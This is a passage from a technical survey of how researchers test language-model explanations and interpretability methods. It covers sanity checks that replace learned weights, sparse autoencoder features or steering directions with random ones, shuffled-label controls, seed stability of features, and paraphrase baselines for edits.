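Score = correlation between the change in the model's answer probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word

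The change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers. A score of 0 means that whether an explanation mentions a word gives no indication of whether the word mattered. Llama 2 models scored lower on commonsense questions (0.04–0.08) than on sentence pairs (0.14–0.41), even though their explanations left out a smaller share of the words that changed their answers (24–32% versus 29–46%). The commonsense explanations repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

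Larger models do better on these tests but still fail some of them. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, another version of their study of commonsense tasks, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models and found that scores rose with size within each family. One of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, changed its answer about whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors when the researchers described a nearby building as "greyish". The probability it gave to "it does not say" fell from 99.8% to 6.1%, and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

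In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. They instead use pairs of real cases, such as two patients who differ in at most two features. Other models predict the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first. For 18 tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, seeing the explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. But in about 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

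## Random features in place of learned ones

The reasons tested so far were pieces of text, but researchers also explain a model's answers by what they find inside it. They might say that it answered "Japan" because a feature for Japanese places was active. They usually find such features with a sparse autoencoder and judge them by standard scores. To test those scores, they replace learned numbers with random ones, either in the language model or in the autoencoder. If a score barely drops, it is poor evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

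### How a sparse autoencoder works

In Gemma 2 2B, a layer's activations at each token are a list of 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the raw list is hard to interpret. One hypothesis is that the model represents each concept as a direction, with more concepts than numbers and only a few concepts active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions by learning to rebuild the activations from a small number of features:

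Feature strengths: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder, W_enc, computes how strongly each feature is active, and f sets most of the strengths in z to zero. Each column of the decoder, W_dec, is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Both b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. In an invented example, the activations at "Tokyo" might be 3 times a direction for capital cities plus 2 times a direction for Japan, with tens of thousands of other features at zero.

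Training minimises this loss:

Loss = average of (‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest features at each token.

Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so features are labelled after training. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes what they have in common. A second model uses that description to predict whether the feature is active in other passages, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

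### Saliency maps from a randomized network

Checking an explanation against a random network comes from work on images. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and continuing until every layer was random. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change can't show what the original network had learned about the images.

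Plain gradients and GradCAM produced clearly different maps after the weights changed. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge by eye. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the correlation between the old and new pixel values, signs included, had dropped to about zero.

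Critics accepted that an explanation should depend on the model but disputed what the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the right map for it could be nearly the same as for the trained network. They designed tasks in which the right maps differ. In one, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained ones.

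Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that pure noise scores extremely well on the test, because two unrelated noise patterns are as dissimilar as the measure requires. They also show that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of a network's activity intact, so a good map should stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions each map ranked highest, they found that Guided Backprop identified the important regions better than plain gradients did.

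Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection can explain this, but the point about intact lower layers can't. Given both criticisms, failing the test is informative only on tasks where explanations of the trained and random networks should differ, and passing it shows little, since noise also passes.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random models

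Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of five versions of the model:

- the ordinary trained model;
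- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each input token.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

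The control scored badly because a given word no longer produced consistent activations. The random models still received real words, and each word had its own fixed vector, so a feature that responded to a single word could get an accurate label, such as "active on the word 'lion'", even though the model had learned nothing. As with the handwritten digits, part of the correct explanation was the same for both networks.

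The random and trained models did differ in some ways. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. In the trained models, later-layer features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature, which rises as the activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because it was also high for the noise control. The gap in interpretability scores was also wider in small models such as Pythia 70M.

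Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found learned computation. They accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. A true feature counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

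| | Equal frequencies: variance explained | Equal: features recovered | Unequal: variance explained | Unequal: features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none | 71% | 7–9% |
| TopK | – | 99.9% | 71% | 43% |

In the first set-up, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about two thirds of the variance. This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit at each token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

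The second set-up is more realistic, with a few common features and many rare ones. The autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features there, but these were the most common ones. The probabilities used in the test imply that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An explanation that relied on a common feature could therefore be sound even if the autoencoder had missed most of the features.

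The features in this test were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Three partly random autoencoders

For real activations, the researchers built three baselines, each with one part fixed at or near random values:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use each one.
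- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each feature are random. The directions and the activation thresholds are learned.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and may move, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they used two other common tests. Probing picks the feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new examples, where guessing is right half the time. Causal editing replaces some of the feature strengths at a word such as "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there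 speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

In the paper's summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing are from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing is from the frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

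| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline came within 0.03 of full training on both probing and editing. The soft-frozen decoder was 0.06 behind on probing, and the frozen decoder was 0.17 behind on editing. Even the frozen decoder's directions were not purely random, because the researchers drew them from a distribution that matched the spread of real activations. When they drew directions uniformly from all possible ones instead, the frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.67 on probing.

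The researchers also ran statistical tests with three training runs per condition, across both models and all the baselines. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the methods are equal. When probing used five features, the gap was also larger than the headline figure, with the fully trained autoencoder wrong on 15% of examples and the best baseline on 20%.

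### What the baselines still learn

The interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. But the baselines behind the headline figures for both scores had fully trained encoders. They show that features can have good labels when their directions are random or nearly random, but they don't show whether this holds when activation patterns are random. The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

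Even so, its probing score of 0.64 is well above chance. With 73,728 features to choose from, some random patterns will happen to match a concept, and the test uses labelled examples to pick the best feature. Korznikov and colleagues make this point, and it is a good reason not to treat one successful feature as proof that the autoencoder isolated a concept.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so every feature can move from almost no similarity with a concept to a similarity of roughly 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any feature can line up exactly with a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Their calculation is correct,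 but a partial match may be enough for an edit to work, especially when the edit uses several features.

They tightened the limit to see how much this freedom matters. The table also includes the frozen decoder with directions drawn uniformly at random, which has none of this freedom.

| Required similarity to random start | Longest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
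|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues read the stability from 0.80 to 0.95 as a sign that the scores don't depend on learned directions. The last row is evidence against this for editing. Fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score by 12 points, three times the drop from full training to a limit of 0.95. Much of the editing score therefore seems to depend on a small learned part of each direction. The probing score didn't fall at that step, which is expected because probing never uses the directions.

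The editing score also has a problem, because an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact and so should earn about half of the available points. One frozen decoder on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and was exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained version. The test could barely distinguish a working autoencoder from a useless one in that layer. The scores on layer 12 of Gemma, which reached 0.72, are more informative.

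### A weak test and a meaningless feature

If random features score as well as learned ones, the score is no evidence that the learned features are meaningful, though they may still be. A summary of the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made the stronger claim that sparse autoencoders fail to reliably decompose a network's internals. The revised version presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against them. The evidence supports the revised wording better, since several of the measures favoured full training.

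Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested many of the same scores by training 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and checking whether those with higher scores had recovered the features better. Probing scores did track recovery on the tasks where they should, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. But when the probes used 16 features, they classified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every trained autoencoder, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score can thus rank autoencoders roughly correctly and still fail to separate the good ones because the test is too easy.

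Two other scores in the same collection did much worse. One ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, and the other fell as an autoencoder trained for longer. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing in this way because both require real language, and there is still no direct evidence that a higher score on either means truer features.

Chanin also measured how much scores vary when the same autoencoder is tested again. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 for one-feature probing or 0.016 for the interpretability test. The headline probing gap of 0.03 is below the threshold for single runs. The interpretability gap is above its threshold, though Korznikov and colleagues ran that test only once.

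### Different seeds, different features

Researchers can also leave the finished autoencoder unchanged, train another from a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, and see whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such autoencoders to make the total similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

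By this definition, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, but its closest partner in the other run responded to fragments of foreign words.

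A researcher who attributes an answer to one feature might have attributed it to a different one if the autoencoder had been trained with another seed, and both labels could have scored well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

The overlap depends on the autoencoder's design and size. Paulo and Belrose found more shared features with the older design, which uses the loss given above, than with TopK. In the Gemini autoencoders of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds fell from 92% with 512 features to 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768.

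Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. The researchers then removed features of each kind and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the rest. Removing stable features hurt prediction far more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to offset their being active less often. The labels of unstable features were also more likely to mention word fragments or punctuation.

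Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region differently. Similarly, a person can describe any position on a map by north and east or by north-east and north-west, so there is no reason to expect two people to choose the same axes. In such a region, the claim that a group of features was active may hold across seeds even if claims about individual features in the group don't.

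Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although the labels could still get high interpretability scores. So the trained model's activations had a structure that the random model's lacked and that the interpretability scores did not detect.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that autoencoders can perform similarly on reconstruction and probing while learning different features. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million on both measures, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

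A feature that appears in every run could still have a wrong label or play no part in a given answer. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match from another seed, using image models such as DINOv2. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. When the researchers shuffled the matches at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the passes depended on the matching. But many matched pairs failed, so two features can point in similar directions without being interchangeable in an explanation.

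## Random directions in tests of what an explanation draws on

Random directions can also help test what a model draws on when it explains itself. When someone asks a model why it chose an answer, the model computes the explanation separately, with the question and the answer already in its prompt. It may draw on the internal state that produced the answer, or it may work out a plausible reason from the text alone. Reading the explanation can't settle which, because if it never mentions something that changed the answer, the model may have ignored that cause while explaining or used it without naming it.

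Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked inside four open models for the influence of a known cause. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, with and without an added sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen the wrong option, even when it had resisted the expert, and let it complete the sentence after "Because".

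| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option (points) | Explanations that credited the expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37 |

The sentence changed most answers in three of the models, yet the explanations rarely mentioned it. Qwen3-8B's explanations credited the expert more often, but mainly on questions where the model had resisted the expert (16.7%, compared with 3.1% where it had followed). Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. A hand check of all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, and the limit had cut off seven of those.

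### Three kinds of internal evidence

Researchers usually support a claim that a model uses some piece of information with one of three kinds of evidence: attribution, transport or recoverability. Each can look favourable for reasons unrelated to that information. Eftekharizadeh therefore pairs each with a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the information under test, here which option the expert named:

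Specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the matched control

This is the content effect again, with an edit to the activations in place of a substituted text.

Attribution is used to find the components of a model that produce an effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 most important of 476 components reproduced the expert's effect on the explanation 2.42 times as well as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. But any component that helps write fluent text may score highly on this measure. On a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, and the effect was small compared with its variation between questions.

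Transport is activation patching from the run in which the model answers to the run in which it explains. Eftekharizadeh measured the change in the probabilities of the explanation's first token, on a scale where 1 is the change from having the expert name a different wrong option. Copying from a run with the original option gave 0.194, and copying from a run with the other option gave 0.189. These figures can be split into two parts:

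Generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.19

Specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

Nearly all of the effect was the same whichever option the expert had named. A misalignment caused this by placing activations from the expert's sentence on unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh corrected it by using a sentence of equal length in which the expert reached no conclusion. The difference between the two sources was then −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). The main text describes the remaining generic part as clearly nonzero, but its interval in the appendix, −0.050 to 0.035, includes zero.

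The generic part can easily mislead. A comparison with a nonexistent option "(Z)" produced a generic effect of −0.053, about ten times larger, but a specific part of only 0.0012.

Recoverability is how well information can be read from the activations. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to each pair of options on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The fitted directions accounted for 94–97% of the variation in how the activations changed when the expert named another option. The option's letter is in the prompt and the best layers were the second and third, which makes this result less impressive. The figure was also almost the same for the two Llama models, at 94% and 95%, although the expert influenced the smaller model's answers less than half as much.

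### The shuffled-label control

To test whether the models used the recovered information when explaining, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations at the last token before the answer. The first edit, erasure, removes the part that lies along a direction:

New activations = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the original list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The second edit, replacement, sets that part to the value it has when the expert names the other option.

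Each edit had two controls. One used a random direction drawn to match the overall pattern of variation in the activations. For the other, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option letters separately for each training question, then fitted a direction with the same procedure. The table gives the effects of erasure in Llama-3.2-3B, with three draws of each control.

| Direction erased | Effect | Size of the edit |
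|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real labels | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Random, matched geometry | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | about 1.9 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.83–1.04 |

Most of the real direction's effect did not depend on having the correct labels, since directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it with edits of about the same size. A comparison with the random direction alone would have made the claim look sound, because the real direction had a larger effect in all three draws, with intervals that excluded zero, even though the random edits were nearly twice as large.

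Eftekharizadeh had set a stricter rule in advance, requiring a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. By that rule, the claim would have passed the random control in only one of the three draws. But the rule ignores the sign of an effect, and the random directions moved the explanation the opposite way from the real direction. They could not have produced the real direction's effect, so the two failures are not good evidence against the claim, though the scrambled labels do cast doubt on it.

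The effect was also tiny, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's sentence. In one of the draws, the written explanation stayed the same in 1,987 of 2,010 cases, counting both edits and all three kinds of direction. In the two Qwen models, erasing the real direction had no detectable effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not show that the explanations used the information. The models could have used it at another layer, across several positions at once, or in a form that a single direction does not capture.

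When the model explains itself, the directions could represent either the option an expert names or the expert's disagreement with the answer under discussion. That answer stays the same throughout, so an expert who names a different option also disagrees with it, and an effect could come from either.

### Unequal edits in the one positive result

Llama-3.2-1B gave the only result that met Eftekharizadeh's criterion. Replacement along the real direction had an effect of 0.00047. Scrambled-label directions reproduced 16–23% of that effect, and random directions reproduced 1–4%. However, the edits along the real direction were almost three times as large as those along the scrambled-label directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random directions. A larger edit could have a larger effect whatever the direction represents.

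The real direction will almost always produce a larger edit than a random one, even when every direction is scaled to the same length. The size of the edit depends on how much the activations differ along the direction between the two runs, and the real direction is fitted to point along that difference.

Judging by the published figures, edit size may not explain the whole result. The scrambled-label edits were 36–39% as large as the real ones but reproduced only 16–23% of the effect. If the effect grew in proportion to edit size, they should have reproduced about 36–39% of it. Size could still explain the gap if the effect grows faster than the edit. Making the edits equal in size would test this directly, but Eftekharizadeh leaves that to a separate study.

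The final test needs fresh questions because an effect found on the questions used to check the design may not hold on others. In the same model, erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the design-check questions, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and could not be distinguished from zero.

### Random positions as a control

Researchers can also keep the kind of edit and randomize where they make it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, took a prompt with written reasoning and patched the activations over that reasoning with ones from a prompt without it. As a control, they patched the same number of positions chosen at random from the rest of the prompt. They then measured how much each change lowered the log-probability of a fixed answer:

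Reasoning drop = max(0, log-probability before − log-probability after patching the reasoning)

Control drop = max(0, log-probability before − log-probability after patching random positions)

Influence = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

Bypass = 1 − influence

A small constant keeps the denominator above zero. The control drop is an average over several random choices. For example, if the reasoning drop is 3 and the control drop is 1, the influence is 2/4, or 0.5.

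The pilot tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on eight handwritten items. Influence was zero on four, including both factual questions. It was 0.08 and 0.13 on two arithmetic items, and 0.37 and 0.56 on two logic items. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that answers often bypass the reasoning.

That conclusion is stronger than the score supports. Suppose the reasoning drop is 3 and the control drop is 3.5. The influence is then zero and the bypass is 1, even though patching the reasoning made the answer about 20 times less likely. A score of zero shows only that the reasoning mattered no more than the random positions. The paper reports large control drops for two of the four items with zero influence. The random positions can also include the final answer stated in the prompt, and losing that may matter more than losing the reasoning.

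A more basic problem is that every prompt, with or without reasoning, already ended with the answer, for instance "Final answer: France". Yet even before patching, the model gave the answer a probability of no more than about 1 in 220,000. The test may therefore have measured how likely the model was to repeat an answer it had just read. If so, it can't show what the model would need to work the answer out.

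### One random direction or many

Random directions are a common control in steering, where researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Researchers usually give the random direction the same length as the learned one and check that the random one has little effect.

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards explaining things by analogy. A judge model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for its analogy, its fluency and whether it addressed the question, and Xu combined the three scores. The learned direction raised the combined score from 3.22 to 3.94. Random directions of the same length left it at about 3.22 at every strength tried.

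The random directions had the same length as the learned direction but disturbed the model less. The learned direction worked best at a strength of 1, and text quality collapsed at 1.5 and above, while the random directions had no visible effect even at 2. A random direction may therefore leave the output unchanged just because it is a weaker disturbance.

In a second study, a random direction clearly changed the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B write stories while they steered it towards or away from social events (events that change relationships between characters). They generated 100 stories for each condition and strength. The table shows how many percentage points the share of social events changed compared with no steering.

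| Direction added | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Away from social events | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random | −6.58 | −7.81 |

The random direction reproduced about a quarter of the decrease, so a comparison with no steering would have overstated how much the learned direction reduced social events. It would have understated the increase by the same number of points. The learned direction still had a large effect of its own in both cases. But Jung and colleagues used only one random direction and acknowledge that it can't show what others would do. A different one might have raised the share of social events or left it unchanged.

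Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much such draws vary. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and compared the learned direction with 320 random ones. They adjusted each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, rather than matching the directions' lengths. The learned direction shifted the score by 4.23, and the random ones shifted it by 1.12 on average. One random direction in twenty exceeded 2.35, more than half the learned effect, but none reached 4.23. A researcher who drew only one could have seen a fairly strong effect or almost none, without knowing which was typical.

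Several random draws can also show that a control is stable. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and the standardized effect for one answer format ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across them. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, found no clear systematic change with random directions. But it generated the control outputs only once, so the result provides little evidence about smaller effects.

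Testing many random directions can show that a seemingly successful direction may be no better than random ones. *CogBias* (2026) compared learned directions that reduced cognitive biases with 100 random ones of the same length. In all eight combinations of model and direction, the learned and random effects were statistically indistinguishable. Where the difference was largest, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087 on average. Most of the reduction would probably have happened with any disturbance of that size, though this does not prove that the two effects were equal.

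### What scrambled labels leave behind

Testing more random directions does not replace the shuffled-label control, because the two controls can give different results for the same learned direction. Luo and colleagues also fitted 320 directions after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within each training pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the learned direction, so it failed the strict significance threshold that it had passed against random directions.

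But the scrambled directions often resembled the learned one. About a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four with larger effects all had similarities above 0.8. Swapping the examples in a pair reverses their difference but leaves it along the same line. Adding more pairs does not help, because the fitted direction is then rescaled to a standard length or strength. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation of the similarity, a measure of its typical size, ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

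A direction that is only partly similar to the learned one can still have most of its effect. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, directions with a similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of the learned direction's effect on average. They argue that the shuffled-label test can still be valid but supports a narrower conclusion, and they recommend reporting the similarities with every such control.

Averages over scrambled directions can hide this resemblance. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested 109 steering settings across seven behaviours and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The learned directions changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random and shuffled-label directions averaged close to zero. A scrambled direction is as likely to point away from the behaviour as towards it, so strong effects of opposite sign would largely cancel.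 Raj also compared each setting with the extremes of its own control draws, but treats this comparison as descriptive because there were only 20 draws of each kind. The results are still good evidence that the learned directions do more than disturb the model.

Eftekharizadeh does not report how similar the scrambled directions were to the real ones, but the edit sizes allow a rough estimate. Because the real direction points almost exactly along the difference between the two runs, the size of an edit along another direction, relative to an edit along the real one, approximates the similarity between the two directions, ignoring its sign. For Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate is about 0.37 for scrambled labels and 0.08 for random directions.

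If the similarity was comparable in Llama-3.2-3B, erasing a scrambled direction would also have removed some of the information about which option the expert named. Erasing a direction has the same effect as erasing its opposite, so these partial overlaps would not cancel out. The 61–76% would then include some influence of the expert's sentence, and the control would have been too strict. Testing scrambled directions with the overlap removed would help show how much of that influence was included.

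## Choosing the substitute and reading the result

In Llama-3.2-3B, the random directions were too lenient a control, and the directions fitted to scrambled labels may have been too strict. Substitute text can also be too lenient or too strict, because a test can only detect the effect of what the substitute removes.

The table compares the nine kinds of test. A null result means the original and the substitute gave results too similar to tell apart, and a positive result means their results clearly differed.

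| Test | What was replaced | What the substitute kept | What it removed | A null result supports | A positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped explanations | Explanations in a prompt's examples | Questions, answers, style | The match with each example | Examples work without matching explanations | Mismatched explanations do worse |
| Filler | Reasoning before the answer | Length, position | All content about the question | This score doesn't require the written content | The content helps or the filler harms |
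| Damaged steps | Part of a finished solution | Length, grammar | Correct values | The model can answer without that part | The model reads that part |
| Inserted sentences | The next sentence of the reasoning | The text before it | The model's own next step | This sentence doesn't steer the outcome | This sentence can steer the outcome |
| Swapped traces | Worked solutions in training data | Format, correct answers | The link to the problem | Learning doesn't require matching solutions | Matching solutions help learning |
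| Planted words | The ending of an uncited passage | The passage that supports the claim | The difference in wording between passages | These words don't attract the citation | Matching words can move a citation |
| Supplied facts | The fact the model said was missing | Length and place of the added sentence | The fact | No detectable response to the fact | A new choice responds to the fact |
| Random features | Learned weights or feature directions | The network's design, some statistics | Some or all of what training added | The score doesn't require what was removed | The score reflects some learning |
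| Random directions | A learned direction | Length or strength of the edit | The concept | No detectable effect of the concept | The concept has an effect, if both edits disturb the model equally |

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

An edit can change many answers for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this with medical exam questions in *Compared to What?*. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender should make no difference, and swapped every gendered word. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

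That figure does not by itself show gender bias. When the researchers reworded one sentence instead, changing about the same share of tokens, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). Gender did seem to affect that model's answers, but by about 1.4 percentage points rather than the full 7.4.

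Yang and colleagues argue that this problem affects every edit to a text. A researcher who wants to change only the patient's gender has to do it by changing words, such as by swapping pronouns or adding "patient gender: female". Each of these edits also changes the grammar, the rhythm or how common the words are. If two ways of stating the same gender lead to different answers, "the effect of gender" has no single value. In causal inference, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect is called treatment variation irrelevance, and this assumption often fails for language models.

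The same argument applies to stated reasons. Replacing a chain of thought removes its reasoning but also changes the vocabulary, the style and how well the text fits the prompt.

Their remedy is to measure how much a harmless edit of the same size does to the same prompt:

Excess for one prompt = change after the target edit − change after the paraphrase

A paired test then checks whether the average excess is above zero. Pairing matters because the answers to some prompts change easily with any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

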